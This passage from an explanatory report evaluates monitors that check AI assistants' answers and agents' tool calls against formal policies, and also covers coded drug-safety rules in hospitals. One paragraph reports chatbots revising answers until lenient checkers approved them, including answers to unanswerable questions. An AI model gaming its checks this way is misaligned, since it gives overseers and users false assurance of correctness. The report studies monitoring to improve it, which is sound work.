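| One judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5 with extended thinking | 622 | 49 | 97.1% | 92.7% | 55.0% |
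| Approve nothing | 0 | 0 | 100% | undefined | 0% |

*Soundness* here is one minus the share of all decisions that are false approvals, or 1 − 10/1,689 = 99.4%. A checker that approves nothing can't make a false approval, so it scores 100%. One that approved 179 answers at random, the same number as Amazon's service, would wrongly approve about 59 and still score 96.5%. An and colleagues acknowledge that the measure rewards abstention, and also report recall. They chose soundness because their customers want to know how likely any given request is to receive a wrong approval.

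A person reading an approved answer will care more about *precision*, the share of approved answers that are correct. Precision was 169/179 = 94.4%, so about one approval in 18 was wrong. *Recall*, the share of correct answers that were approved, was 169/1,131 = 14.9%, so the service withheld approval from about six of every seven correct answers.

The model judges are nearly as precise as Amazon's service. The single judge with extended thinking approved nearly four times as many correct answers as the service, and its precision was 1.7 points lower, a difference that could easily be chance. It made more false approvals mainly because it approved so many more answers. Still, none of the judges made as few as 10 false approvals, so a company that needs very few may prefer the service despite its low recall.

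Requiring three translations to agree cut false approvals from 27 to 10. If the translations had failed independently, the expected number would have been well below one. All three translations used the same unvetted policies, so some of the remaining ten may come from wrong rules in those policies, which retranslating cannot fix. Since every answer appears three times, the ten could come from as few as four different answers.

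AWS advertises "up to 99% accuracy at detecting correct responses" in *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025) and repeats the 99% in *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails adds automated reasoning checks in Sydney* (2026). The 2025 announcement gives no test or formula for this figure. In An and colleagues' results, the only figure near 99% is soundness. Accuracy in the usual sense, the share of all decisions that were right, was 42%, and the service detected 14.9% of correct responses. AWS's post about policy refinement limits the claim to "unambiguous translations", which excludes many of the hard cases.

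### What vetting and feedback add

An and colleagues also tested the effect of vetting on Ryanair's refund policy, using 62 test statements. Without vetting, the service approved 11 of the 44 correct statements and 2 of the 18 others. After several hours of human vetting, it approved 20 of the correct statements and none of the others. This is encouraging, but the true approval rate for the other kind of statement could still be as high as 15%, and the reviewers had used some of the tests during vetting.

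Much of the work concerned exceptions. The policy first rules out refunds for passengers who didn't travel on a flight that operated, then later grants a refund to anyone denied boarding. The software turned both into absolute rules, so a question about denied boarding came back as Impossible, along with the two conflicting rules. The labeller had interpreted the question correctly, and the mistake was in the policy model.

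A chatbot can also use the findings to correct its answers. With policies from six businesses, the share of answers that the service rated Valid rose from 9% to 46% after three rounds of revision. The same service judged the revised answers, so the increase partly measures how well the chatbot learned to pass its checks.

On the policy questions, a single model judge (Claude Sonnet 3.7) approved 42% of answers at first and 95% after one revision. After up to ten revisions, it had approved answers to all 14 questions that human annotators had marked as unanswerable from the document. Three judges that had to agree approved answers to 9 of the 14, and Amazon's service approved an answer to 1. A chatbot can evidently satisfy a lenient checker easily by trying again, so strictness matters more when the chatbot gets several attempts.

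AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails add new policy refinement workflows* (June 2026) announced two tools that automate part of the vetting. One changes the rules until the company's tests pass. In AWS's example, the policy grants parental leave to a part-time employee after eight months because no rule excludes part-time staff, so the user tells the tool to add one. The other tool rewrites vague variable descriptions and merges overlapping variables so that the translations agree more often. A person has to approve every change.

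These tools should save a lot of tedious work, but passed tests and agreement between models are only indirect evidence of accuracy. The service also produces a "fidelity report" that scores the revised rules against the source document. AWS recommends comparing the scores before and after a change, which could reveal rules that were changed to pass a test and now match the policy less closely.

### Structured output and tool calls

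Developers can avoid much of this difficulty by having the model put important facts in fixed fields, such as `amount = 80`, instead of sentences. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* describes a system that checks tool calls and makes the model replace any forbidden call with a permitted one. The paper reports 100% compliance with the system's rules, even under attack, but this result doesn't cover what the agent tells the user.

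The prose that accompanies a structured field can still contradict it. Suppose the airline's assistant returns this:

| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| `refund_promised` | false |
| `amount` | 0 |
| `message` | "Don't worry, you'll have your $80 back by Friday." |

A monitor that checks only the first two fields finds nothing wrong, but the customer sees only the message. The developer can prevent the contradiction by generating the message from the fields with a fixed template, though this makes replies stiffer. If the assistant needs to write freely, a labeller has to compare the message with the fields. This is easier than extracting every fact from scratch because each field gives the labeller a specific question to answer, such as whether the message promises money when `refund_promised` is false.

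A field can also be wrong when the message agrees with it, so the payment system, not the model, should fill in a field like `payment_confirmed`.

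## Acting on a verdict and measuring the monitor in use

Once a monitor reports a violation, something has to happen. In Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, the author of a rule can choose among four responses: stop the agent, ask the user, have the model reconsider, or carry out a predefined action. A company that also checks written replies has a slightly longer list:

| Response | Example | Where it makes sense |
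|---|---|---|
| Log | Record that a summary exceeded 100 words | Minor breaches, and new rules on trial |
| Warn | Add "Check this dose with a pharmacist" to a reply | The user has time to act on the warning |
| Block | Refuse an $80 refund that nobody approved | Actions that are hard to undo |
| Regenerate with an explanation | Return a draft with the note "A child's dose needs a referral" | Faults the model can probably fix |
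| Ask the user | "How old is the patient?" | The verdict depends on a fact the user knows |
| Pass to a person | Send a disputed cancellation to staff | High stakes, or several failed attempts |

### Choosing a response

Whether a check must finish before an output takes effect depends largely on whether anyone can undo that effect. An airline can reverse a wrong seat change the next day, so logging it may be enough. But it can't easily recover money sent to a stranger's account, and a parent may act on wrong dosing advice within minutes, so in these cases the check has to finish first.

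A warning only helps if someone has time to react. *ProbGuard* (2025) describes a system that predicts violations from earlier runs. Dantas and colleagues report that in driving tests the system warned of violations up to 15.84 seconds in advance, without false alarms.

An undecided verdict needs a response too. If the trace is unfinished, the monitor can usually wait until the task ends. *MENTOR* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) describes a guard that prevents an agent from declaring its task finished while a duty is outstanding, up to a limit on the number of calls. If a fact is missing, the assistant can ask for it, though a database is a better source where one exists. *Reason Less, Verify More* (Reddy, Challaram and Basu, 2026) tested an airline agent with a customer who gave false information to obtain a forbidden cancellation. The agent handled the case correctly in all 16 runs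 with a check that read the booking record, and in at most one run in 16 without it.

The check can also crash. When it does, Reddy and colleagues' software lets the call through so that a bug doesn't block customers. That seems reasonable for a seat change but not for a large payment.

Most chatbots stream their replies to the user as the model writes them, so a monitor that checks the finished reply is too late to block it. To block a reply in time, the developer has to hold the text back until the check is complete, and a user who would have started reading almost at once may wait ten seconds. Releasing one sentence at a time shortens the wait, but some rules can only be checked against the whole reply. Under the children's dosing rule, "Give him 5 ml" looks like a violation until the next sentence tells the parent to ask a pharmacist first. Tool calls are easier to hold back, because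 the software runs a call only after the model has finished writing it.

### How many alarms are right

Suppose an assistant gives 10,000 answers a day and 0.5% of them violate a rule. The monitor catches 95% of violations and wrongly flags 1% of acceptable answers. The second column of figures shows what happens if violations are ten times rarer:

| | 0.5% in violation | 0.05% in violation |
|---|---|---|
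| Answers in violation | 50 | 5 |
| True alarms | 47.5 | 4.75 |
| Missed violations | 2.5 | 0.25 |
| False alarms | 99.5 | 99.95 |
| Share of alarms that are right | 32% | 4.5% |

In the first case, about 47 alarms are true and 100 are false, so roughly one alarm in three is correct. In the second, only about one in 22 is correct, although the monitor is just as accurate. Most alarms are false because the 1% of acceptable answers flagged by mistake outnumber the violations.

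In general, if p is the share of answers in violation, c the share of violations caught and f the false alarm rate, then

`share of alarms that are right = p × c / (p × c + (1 − p) × f)`

Catching more violations would barely help in the second case. Even if the monitor caught all five, only 4.8% of its alarms would be correct. To get back to one correct alarm in three, the company would have to cut the false alarm rate from 1% to 0.1%.

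These numbers affect the choice of response to a flagged answer. Blocking every flagged answer means refusing about 100 acceptable ones a day. Having staff review them all, at three minutes each, takes over seven hours a day in the first case. In the second case, staff spend about five hours to find five violations, and they may start approving flagged answers without reading them, much as doctors override many drug alerts. Regenerating the answer is less disruptive, because a false alarm only delays the reply by a few seconds and perhaps makes it slightly stiffer.

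Tests that contain mostly violations can hide how often a monitor's alarms would be false in ordinary use. Wang and colleagues gave a coding agent only risky instructions, and their rules flagged 333 of the resulting programs. The researchers inspected these and judged 58 harmless, so about 83% of the alarms were correct. Ordinary programming requests produce far fewer dangerous programs, so the share of correct alarms would presumably be much lower.

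### Whether agents still finish their tasks

Blocking a harmful action is of limited use if the agent then can't do its job. *The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) reports the most pessimistic result. It tested two fairly small open models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B, on the airline and retail tasks of τ-bench. In the guarded version, the same model also served as a verifier, which read each proposed action and rejected any that seemed to break the policy. The agent was told why and could revise its proposal, but after three rejections the last proposal went through. The paper reports that the verifier intercepted up to 94% of forbidden actions, and that in most settings under 5% of tasks were completed without violations.

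The paper's results don't show that blocking ruined the agents' work. The agents completed between 0% and 2.6% of tasks safely without a verifier, and between 0% and 4.7% with one that knew the policy. Episodes with a rejection but no tool error succeeded 18.7% of the time, safely or not, compared with 21.3% for episodes with neither. Episodes with both succeeded only 7.7% of the time, but those with a tool error alone succeeded only 13.1% of the time. The agents mostly broke rules by supplying made-up details, and the verifier was unlikely to catch this because its instructions told it to approve every lookup.

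The 94% interception rate comes from a single setting, GPT-OSS-20B on retail tasks, where nearly every task the guarded agent completed still contained a violation. These findings are hard to reconcile unless the interception rate leaves out many of the violations that the later audit counted.

*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (December 2025) reports much better results on the same benchmark. Its system, Agent-C, uses a solver to find forbidden calls before they run and makes the model replace them. With an open model, Agent-C can discard just the faulty part and make the model less likely to write it again, but with a closed model it has to prompt again from the start.

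Every Agent-C run complied with the rules, which the blocking made almost certain, as in Hong and colleagues' experiments. Task success also rose. On retail tasks, the share completed without a violation increased from 76.5% to 80.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 11.3% to 42.1% for the small Qwen3-8B.

Several differences could explain the gap between the two studies:

- **Benchmark.** The tasks are the same, but the standards differ. Sah and colleagues used a separate audit that counted any made-up identifier, while the Agent-C team measured compliance with the rules that Agent-C enforces.
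- **Models.** Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 are much stronger than the models Sah and colleagues used. This can't be the whole explanation, because Qwen3-8B is slightly smaller than GLM-4-9B and gained the most.
- **Response.** Sah and colleagues relied on a small model to judge actions and on the same model to think of an alternative. Agent-C uses fixed rules for the judgement and keeps generating until it finds a permitted call or runs out of attempts.

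The response probably matters most. He, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Soteria*, go further than Agent-C and prepare the alternative in advance. Before the agent calls any tool, a model writes a plan with branches for different results, and a proof checker tests every branch against the rules. If the monitor later blocks a call, the agent can see which steps of the plan remain. The table compares these guards on retail tasks, counting only tasks completed without a violation. (He and colleagues used the newer τ²-bench.)

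| Study | Agent | Guard | Without guard | With guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sah and colleagues | GPT-OSS-20B | Same model judges, agent revises | 0.0% | 0.6% |
| *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* | Qwen3-32B | Separate model judges and rejects | 25.5% | 9.6% |
| | Qwen3-32B | AgentSpec's fixed rules reject | 25.5% | 37.4% |
| | Qwen3-32B | Agent-C generates another call | 25.5% | 53.3% |
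| He and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.6 | AgentSpec's fixed rules reject | 46.5% | 37.7% |
| | Claude Opus 4.6 | Soteria blocks and offers a checked plan | 46.5% | 90.4% |

Guards that only reject can help or hurt, while those that also supply a next step helped in both studies. Some of Soteria's gain comes from the plans themselves, which include ready-made procedures for common requests. But in a separate test on airline tasks, Gemini 3 Flash completed 62% of tasks with a plan, whether or not the monitor was on. Without the monitor, it completed only 38% of tasks free of violations, compared with the full 62% when the monitor was on. Blocking apparently didn't lower the completion rate there because the agent had a next step to take.

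Reddy and colleagues help explain when simple rejection is enough. The airline tools in τ²-bench carry out forbidden changes, and 78% of the failures by a weak agent, GPT-4o mini, left a wrong booking and no error message. Four fixed checks that rejected forbidden calls and returned a reason raised its task success from 29.6% to 42.0%. GPT-5.2's success rose from 61.2% to 71.6%, although the team ran that test only once. The retail tools already reject many forbidden calls, so the checks could add little. On eight retail tasks, success fell from 62.5% to 57.8%, largely because a faulty check blocked corrected calls that the tool would have accepted.

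Anand and colleagues found that when a guard only blocks a call, the agent often repeats it. Their own guard quotes the broken rule and suggests a permitted next call. With this guard, GPT-5.4 mini got 40% of τ²-bench retail tasks right in all five attempts, up from 21%. The guard doesn't check what the agent writes to a customer, so these results don't apply to advice given in prose.

Blocking can still interfere with safe tasks. In Wang and colleagues' tests with a household robot, fixed rules stopped every hazardous task but also cut the completion of safe tasks from 58.6% to 54.3%.

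In their August 2026 survey, Dantas and colleagues rate this evidence using GRADE, a four-level scale from medicine. They give the lowest rating, "Very Low", to two claims: that enforcement reduces safe task completion, and that it achieves full conformance in narrow domains. This rating means the true figures probably differ substantially from those reported. Their reasons include the small number of studies, the narrow range of tasks and, for the first claim, missing confidence intervals.

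The low rating seems fair for the exact percentages. But the first claim also misdescribes its only source, since safe completion in Sah and colleagues' study was about as low without enforcement as with it. The survey's main search ended in May 2026, before Soteria, MENTOR and the paper by Reddy and colleagues appeared. All three add support for giving the agent a way forward, though they still rely on simulated tasks.

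### Changing rules and finding misses

Policies change after the monitor goes live. If the airline lowers its approval limit from $50 to $40 on 1 March, someone has to update the formula and its tests the same day. Each log entry should record which versions of the rule, labeller and model produced it. Otherwise, an auditor in April can't tell whether an unapproved $45 refund was a violation when the assistant made it. Before switching, the airline can replay last month's traces under the new rule and review the verdicts that change.

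Rules can also be wrong from the start. He and colleagues spent a few hours formalising each benchmark's policies into 24 to 41 formulas. While auditing their results, they found that some formulas misrepresented the policy and that they had left out some rules. A company should probably expect to make similar corrections in the first weeks of use.

It helps to count right and wrong alarms separately for each rule. Reddy and colleagues compared the calls blocked by five checks with the benchmark's correct solutions. Overall, 257 of 320 blocks (80%) were right. The cancellation check was right all 161 times, but the baggage check was right only 2 times out of 42, and removing it slightly improved task success. The team had chosen its checks using GPT-4o mini, and the same checks worsened results on three tasks with GPT-5.2, which is a reason to repeat the audit when the model changes.

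Checking alarms doesn't uncover missed violations, so someone also has to read a sample of the outputs that passed. This takes a lot of reading when violations are rare. In the first base-rate example, about 9,853 answers pass each day and 2.5 of them are violations. A reviewer who reads 200 of them at random has about a 5% chance of finding one. If a random sample of n answers contains no violations, the true rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. For 200 answers that limit is 1.5%, or about 148 missed violations a day. Lowering it to five a day would require reading about 6,000 answers and finding no violations.

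It is more efficient to sample only answers where a violation is possible. If 500 of each day's passed answers concern refunds, finding no violations in a sample of 600 of them, collected over several days, limits missed refund violations to about 2.5 a day. The company shouldn't use the monitor's own labeller to pick out these answers, because it would leave out the same ones that the monitor failed to recognise. Staff can also plant known violations and count how many the monitor catches, although planted cases may be easier to spot than real ones.

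### Running time and cost

Fixed checks are fast. Wang and colleagues report delays of milliseconds, as does *ProbGuard*, and Li and colleagues found that their solver-based system took no longer on long traces than on short ones. Dantas and colleagues write that only one of six enforcement systems has a reported overhead figure, but this seems to be an undercount, because the ProbGuard and Agent-C papers also give figures.

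Acting on a verdict usually takes more time and computation than the check itself. With Qwen3-32B, Agent-C took an average of 480 seconds per task, compared with 333 for the unguarded agent. Sah and colleagues' agents used 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens (the word fragments that models process and companies pay for) when they had to plan and verify each action.

On retail tasks with Claude Opus 4.6, Soteria cost more per task than the unguarded agent ($0.64 compared with $0.37), mainly because it writes a new plan after each customer message. But Soteria completed a larger share of tasks without a violation, so it cost less for each task completed that way, about $0.71 compared with $0.80.

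## What coded drug-safety rules show about medical requirements

For decades, hospitals have used software to check prescriptions against written rules. These programs, called clinical decision support systems, warn a doctor when a prescription clashes with the patient's other drugs or with a *contraindication*, a condition in which doctors should not use a drug because the risk outweighs any likely benefit. They are good evidence of how far medical requirements can be formalised because much of a patient's record is already in coded fields, which leaves less text to interpret than a chatbot's monitor faces. The remaining problems come mostly from the rules and from gaps in the data.

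### Turning the STOPP/START criteria into code

One well-documented case is STOPP/START, a pair of prescribing lists for patients aged 65 and older. STOPP lists prescriptions that may be inappropriate, and START lists drugs that doctors often fail to prescribe when they should. Nineteen experts from 13 European countries agreed on the second version, which has 80 STOPP criteria and 34 START criteria.

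Many of the criteria are not explicit, though they are meant to be. Sallevelt, Huibers and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluation of clarity of the STOPP/START criteria for clinical applicability*, rated how clearly each criterion states what to do, when and why, from the viewpoint of a junior doctor or pharmacist. Only 13 STOPP and 4 START criteria, 15% of the total, scored highly on every element they were rated on. The condition (the "when") was highly clear in 38 of the 114 criteria. Conditions that used laboratory results were the clearest, because they often included a number.

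Many of the unclear criteria had familiar faults, such as "severe" without a threshold or a list that begins with "e.g." Other faults require medical knowledge to spot. For example, one criterion recommends folic acid for patients taking methotrexate but omits that this applies only to patients on a low weekly dose.

Experts still coded nearly all of the criteria. In *Conversion of STOPP/START version 2 into coded algorithms for software implementation*, Huibers, Sallevelt and colleagues (2019) report that a multidisciplinary panel reached consensus on 76 of the 80 STOPP criteria and all 34 START criteria in a four-round procedure. The resulting 110 algorithms use international codes for drugs, diagnoses and laboratory tests. Only 17 criteria were clear throughout, so the panel must have supplied much of the precision itself. For example, published lists of anticholinergic drugs (which block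 a chemical messenger in the nervous system) differ, so experts had to choose which drugs a criterion about them covers.

The software used in a later trial at four European hospitals included 79 of the STOPP criteria, according to Sallevelt, Huibers and colleagues (2021), in *Frequency and Acceptance of Clinical Decision Support System-Generated STOPP/START Signals*. It therefore apparently included at least three on which the panel had not reached consensus. The only STOPP criterion it left out concerns "Any drug prescribed beyond the recommended duration, where treatment duration is well defined." To apply this, a program would need a recommended duration for every use of every drug. A narrower criterion, against more than three months of corticosteroids as the only treatment for rheumatoid arthritis, is much easier to code.

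The table shows three criteria, the last one shortened, with simplified codings for illustration. (eGFR is a measure of kidney function, and colchicine is a gout drug.)

| Criterion | Possible coded form | What the coding decides or loses |
|---|---|---|
| Stop: "Colchicine if eGFR <10 ml/min/1.73 m2" | `colchicine ∧ eGFR < 10 → flag` | How recent the kidney test must be |
| Stop: "Benzodiazepines for ≥4 weeks" | `benzodiazepine ∧ days ≥ 28 → flag` | Which drugs count, and whether a gap between prescriptions restarts the count |
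| Start: a statin for vascular disease, unless the patient is over 85 or at the end of life | `vascular ∧ age ≤ 85 ∧ ¬statin → suggest` | The end-of-life exception is gone |

The trial's software dropped the end-of-life exception. Even choosing the drug codes can introduce errors. The international drug classification lists most benzodiazepines, a family of sedatives, under anxiety drugs or sleep drugs, but it lists clonazepam under epilepsy drugs. A rule that names only the first two groups will miss clonazepam.

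The logic is simple. *Adaptive questionnaires for facilitating patient data entry in clinical decision support systems* gives a general form for the rules: some conditions must be present, others must be absent, and at least one from each group of alternatives must hold. Propositional logic is enough to express this once a program has compared the numbers with their limits, and nearly all the difficulty is in defining the propositions.

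When a criterion was hard to translate, the trial team preferred to flag too much rather than too little. This resembles choosing a sufficient formula, which also produces false alarms.

By contrast, 11 of the 79 STOPP rules never produced a signal across 826 patients. This is unsurprising for the rule on ticlopidine, an old drug that doctors now rarely prescribe. But the rule against taking two or more anticholinergic drugs together also never fired, although these drugs are common and the patients took a median of ten drugs each. It may be that no patient took such a combination, or the coded rule may be vacuous, like the airline's rule about negative refunds.

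### Data that records don't hold

A coded rule is only useful if the record contains the facts it needs. In *Potentially inappropriate prescribing in polymedicated older adults with atrial fibrillation and multimorbidity*, Amrouch, Vetrano and colleagues (2024) applied rules based on Huibers and colleagues' algorithms to Swedish national registers covering 203,042 people with an irregular heartbeat. They could use 52 of the 80 STOPP criteria and 20 of the 34 START criteria, or 63% overall, although experts had coded 96% of the same list.

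A study of a different database, *Application of the STOPP/START criteria to a medical record database*, reports a similar share, 65%. The main obstacles were missing information about how severe a condition was and diagnosis codes that didn't cover the criteria. *Applying STOPP Guidelines in Primary Care Through Electronic Medical Record Decision Support* is more positive about the wording of the rules, reporting that most could be given computable definitions. But that study also had to exclude several rules because the software couldn't reach the necessary parts of the record.

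Missing data can also produce a wrong answer without any warning. The Swedish drug register covers prescriptions that pharmacies dispense but not over-the-counter medicines. Vitamin D and calcium were among the most common apparent omissions, affecting 13.4% of patients. Under the closed-world assumption, which treats anything unrecorded as false, patients who bought these supplements without a prescription would have been counted as not taking them.

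Some software can help find data that a hospital already holds. *Automation of Living Clinical Practice Guideline Development*, a review covering 26 studies on making guidelines computable, describes a tool called KDOM that generates database queries to match a guideline's terms to a hospital's records. KDOM can't supply facts that nobody recorded. A chatbot usually has less data than a hospital, since its only information about a user's kidneys may be what the user has typed.

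### Whether two people would write the same rule

Experts can code the same written rule in different ways, so the text does not fully determine the coded form. *The Health Archetype Language (HAL-42)* describes a test in which four experts independently encoded ten rules and ran them on the records of 17,731 patients. They agreed 74.8% of the time. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance (0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect), was 0.49. From these two figures, chance agreement works out to about 50%, so the experts' agreement was roughly halfway between chance and perfect.

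The researchers found no significant difference between easy and complex rules, but with only three of each, they were very unlikely to detect one. They recommend more training in the language. Training would probably reduce mistakes in the code, but two well-trained people can still disagree about what a vague rule means.

The Logical Elements Rule Method (LERM) is a way to find such problems before anyone writes software. An informatics specialist breaks an "if … then" rule into its parts, and a clinician checks that the meaning hasn't changed. The parts are then arranged in conjunctive normal form, a series of "or" groups joined by "and". For example, "if a patient with diabetes takes an ACE inhibitor or a diuretic" becomes `diabetes ∧ (ace_inhibitor ∨ diuretic)`. If the specialist can't say exactly when one of the parts is true, the rule isn't ready for software.

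*Application of the logical elements rule method for formalization of clinical rules* reports a trial of the method (LERM) on 40 rules that researchers already used to judge the quality of prescribing. Five could not be formalised because their decision criteria were unclear. The team also had to add a time frame for every drug. "Takes a diuretic" might refer to drugs taken before the hospital stay, current drugs, newly prescribed drugs or drugs on the discharge list, and a diuretic can easily appear in one of these groups but not another.

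Doctors followed the five unclear rules significantly less often than the others. It seems plausible that a rule too vague for a program is also hard for a doctor to follow. However, someone had to interpret the vague rules to score whether doctors had followed them, so part of the difference may come from the scoring.

The original study, *LERM (Logical Elements Rule Method)*, found that the method was reliable between users, and that giving them a standard medical terminology made them more consistent but increased the error rate. For example, if the terminology has a code for "heart failure" but none for "severe heart failure", everyone encoding a rule about severe heart failure may pick the same code, and their rules will then cover too many patients. Agreement between encoders therefore doesn't show that they are right, just as agreement between repeated samples from a language model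 doesn't show that the samples are right.

### How often doctors accept the warnings

The hospital trial also tested whether the coded STOPP/START rules gave useful advice. A physician and a pharmacist reviewed every signal and decided whether it made sense for the patient. The software produced 5,080 signals, with at least one for 99% of the patients. The reviewers accepted 39.1% of the signals.

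Acceptance varied enormously between rules:

| Advice | Signals | Accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Start vitamin D in people who are housebound, have falls or have low bone density | 99 | 75.8% |
| Stop a benzodiazepine taken for four weeks or more | 181 | 64.1% |
| Stop a drug that has no evidence-based reason | 1,412 | 54.2% |
| Stop a duplicate drug from the same class | 503 | 26.0% |
| Stop a blood-thinning drug because of a significant bleeding risk | 75 | 4.0% |
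| Start a strong opioid when weaker painkillers are inadequate | 162 | 2.5% |

The overall figure slightly understates how many signals were useful. A patient taking an opioid without a laxative triggered two signals, one to stop the opioid and one to start a laxative, and the reviewers could accept only one. But the trial's patients were unusually likely to need changes to their prescriptions, since all were at least 70, with three or more chronic conditions and five or more regular drugs. In a healthier population, the share of useful signals would probably be lower, for the same reason that most alarms are false when violations are rare.

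A separate trial, SENATOR, sent similar signals directly to the doctors treating the patients. Sallevelt and colleagues report that the doctors acted on only 15% of the signals, although a pharmacist and a physician who later reviewed them judged 39% to be of possible or definite clinical importance. So even relevant advice often had no effect when it arrived among many irrelevant warnings.

Ordinary prescription alerts show the same pattern. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* reviews 23 studies in which experts judged whether doctors had been right to override an alert. Average override rates ran from 46.2% to 96.2%, with these ranges for the main types:

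| Type of alert | Overridden | Overrides judged appropriate |
|---|---|---|
| Drug allergy | 46–95% | 63.4–100% |
| Interaction between drugs | 56.3–95.6% | 0–95% |
| Dose | 82–96.8% | 43.9–88.8% |
| Kidney function | 74.4–97.1% | 27–87.5% |
| Drugs for older patients | 2.1–87.1% | 14.3–57% |

The ranges are too wide for a single typical figure. Experts within each study agreed well about which overrides were appropriate (kappa 0.79 to 0.97), so most of the spread presumably comes from differences between hospitals, alert systems and standards of judgement. The kidney alerts are the closest in this table to contraindications, and in at least one study most overrides of them were mistakes.

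A larger study of drug interactions, *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, covers 24,849 alerts in American primary care between 2009 and 2011. The clinics had already filtered out many unimportant warnings, and doctors still overrode 60% of the rest. Reviewers judged 338 of 496 sampled overrides (68.2%) appropriate. The other 158 exposed patients to risks such as a sharp fall in blood pressure or serotonin syndrome, a dangerous drug reaction. The sample came from the 62 prescribers who overrode alerts most often, so the proportion judged appropriate may differ for other prescribers.

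A doctor who overrides an alert may still follow its advice. At a Saudi hospital in 2020, physicians overrode 92.2% of 7,098 drug interaction alerts (Alanazi, alalawi and Aldosari, 2023, *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems*). The most common reasons they gave were that they would monitor the patient (33%) or adjust the dose (27.1%) as recommended. In these cases they kept both drugs, which a rule of the form `drug_a → ¬drug_b` would forbid. The rule `(drug_a ∧ drug_b) → (monitoring ∨ dose_adjusted)` allows both drugs if the patient is monitored or the dose is adjusted, which is appropriate at least for combinations that are safe under supervision.

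### When a correctly coded rule is too blunt

Some of the rejected STOPP/START signals came from poor coding. The team had simplified several criteria and deliberately flagged too much. But better coding would not have prevented every rejection, because a rule can match its written source exactly and still be wrong for the patient.

STOPP/START describes what is usually best for someone with a particular condition, but most older patients have several. In the trial, after adjusting for other factors, the share of STOPP signals that reviewers accepted was 11.8 percentage points lower for patients with more than nine conditions than for those with fewer than seven. A plausible reason is that another illness often rules out the recommended change.

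Two sound rules can also give conflicting advice. One START criterion recommends a beta blocker for ischaemic heart disease, and a STOPP criterion warns against combining a beta blocker with the heart drugs verapamil or diltiazem:

`heart_disease ∧ ¬beta_blocker → suggest_beta_blocker`

`beta_blocker ∧ (verapamil ∨ diltiazem) → flag`

For a patient with heart disease who already takes verapamil, the first rule recommends a drug that the second will flag once the doctor prescribes it. Sallevelt and colleagues suggest merging such criteria. Adding `¬verapamil ∧ ¬diltiazem` to the first rule would stop that recommendation, but someone would still have to decide how to treat the heart disease.

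Such conflicts become harder to find as the lists grow. *STOPP/START criteria for potentially inappropriate prescribing in older people* presents a third version with 190 criteria, up from 114, which raises the number of possible pairs from 6,441 to 17,955. Most pairs consist of unrelated criteria, and a solver could search them if the coded rules share their propositions.

The reviewers' judgement also varied. Although all the teams had the same training, the Irish team's adjusted acceptance rate was higher than the Swiss team's by 26.8 percentage points for STOPP signals and 31.1 points for START signals. Sallevelt and colleagues think that differences in experience and higher staff turnover in Switzerland may explain the gap. Acceptance is therefore an imperfect measure of whether a rule is right. A hospital that adjusted its rules until its own staff accepted them might end up with rules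 that staff elsewhere would reject.

The rules also don't cover everything that can go wrong, so a patient can pass every check and still have a serious problem with their medication. *Majority of drug-related problems identified during medication review* compared the first version of STOPP/START with the problems that community pharmacists had found, and most of those problems had no matching criterion.

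Doctors can override a blunt alert because they know the patient, but a chatbot's user can't override an automatic block. For a rule as blunt as the one about strong opioids, a question or a warning would be better than a block.

### Moving from text to software in stages

Hospitals that each code the same guideline separately repeat the work and may reach different results. *Enhancing narrative clinical guidance with computer-readable artifacts* attributes these differences to assumptions, gaps and ambiguities in the guidelines. The World Health Organization (WHO) set up a framework called SMART Guidelines in 2021 to make the translation more consistent. It has five levels, shown here with an invented rule about a drug X:

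| Level | Form | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Narrative | Guideline text | "Avoid drug X in severe kidney disease" |
| 2. Operational | Definitions and decision tables in ordinary language | "Severe" means an eGFR below 30 on the latest test |
| 3. Machine-readable | The same rule with standard codes | A coded drug, a coded test and the limit 30 |
| 4. Executable | Working software | An alert when a doctor prescribes X |
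| 5. Dynamic | Software that adapts to new data | The alert changes as evidence accumulates |

The second level is probably the most useful for safety, because a doctor can read it. If a decision table gives a limit of 30 when it should be 45, a kidney specialist can notice the mistake without reading code. WHO publishes this level as Digital Adaptation Kits. *Transitioning to Digital Systems* describes the first of them, for HIV and for sexual and reproductive health.

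Countries can adapt a kit before anyone builds software from it, and *Localizing WHO SMART guidelines-Digital Adaptation Kits (DAKs) for country impact* describes this work in Cameroon, Ethiopia, Ghana and Zambia. Local changes are often necessary. In the STOPP/START trial, for example, the two vaccination criteria had different settings in different countries because national vaccination programmes differed.

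A smaller project used a similar intermediate step for drugs that increase the risk of falls. *Development of the ADFICE_IT clinical decision support system to assist deprescribing* explains that the team took advice from over 30 guidelines and replaced LERM's usual logical arrangement with three lists for each rule: drugs to include, drugs to exclude, and conditions that change the advice. These lists can express less than general logic, but clinicians can check them more easily.

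### Language models as rule writers

A language model could do some of this work by drafting decision tables or suggesting codes for a diagnosis. There seem to be few accuracy figures for models that encode drug labels, and the tests on other clinical rules need careful interpretation.

*Large language models and conditional rules in clinical decision support systems* describes one such test, in which models wrote rules for triage (deciding how urgently each patient needs care). The researchers ran patient data through these rules and through the rules already used in a clinical system called PiMS. They defined accuracy as the percentage of patients for whom both sets of rules gave the same triage level. They also counted the conditions in each set to measure how easy it was to understand.

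This measures how well a model reproduces an existing system. If 80% of patients belong in the least urgent group, a rule that puts everyone there would score 80% even though it would misclassify every emergency. The measure also treats the existing rules as correct, so correcting a crude rule would lower a model's score.

A more informative test would give a model the original STOPP/START text and compare its output with Huibers and colleagues' published algorithms, one criterion at a time. A solver or a set of test patients could reveal where the two disagree, and a pharmacist could judge which version is right. The models' training data may include those algorithms, so the test should also include criteria that are new in STOPP/START version 3. It should count how often a model flags a criterion as ambiguous, since the experts needed four rounds of discussion to settle what the criteria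 meant.

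## Worked example: checking advice about metformin

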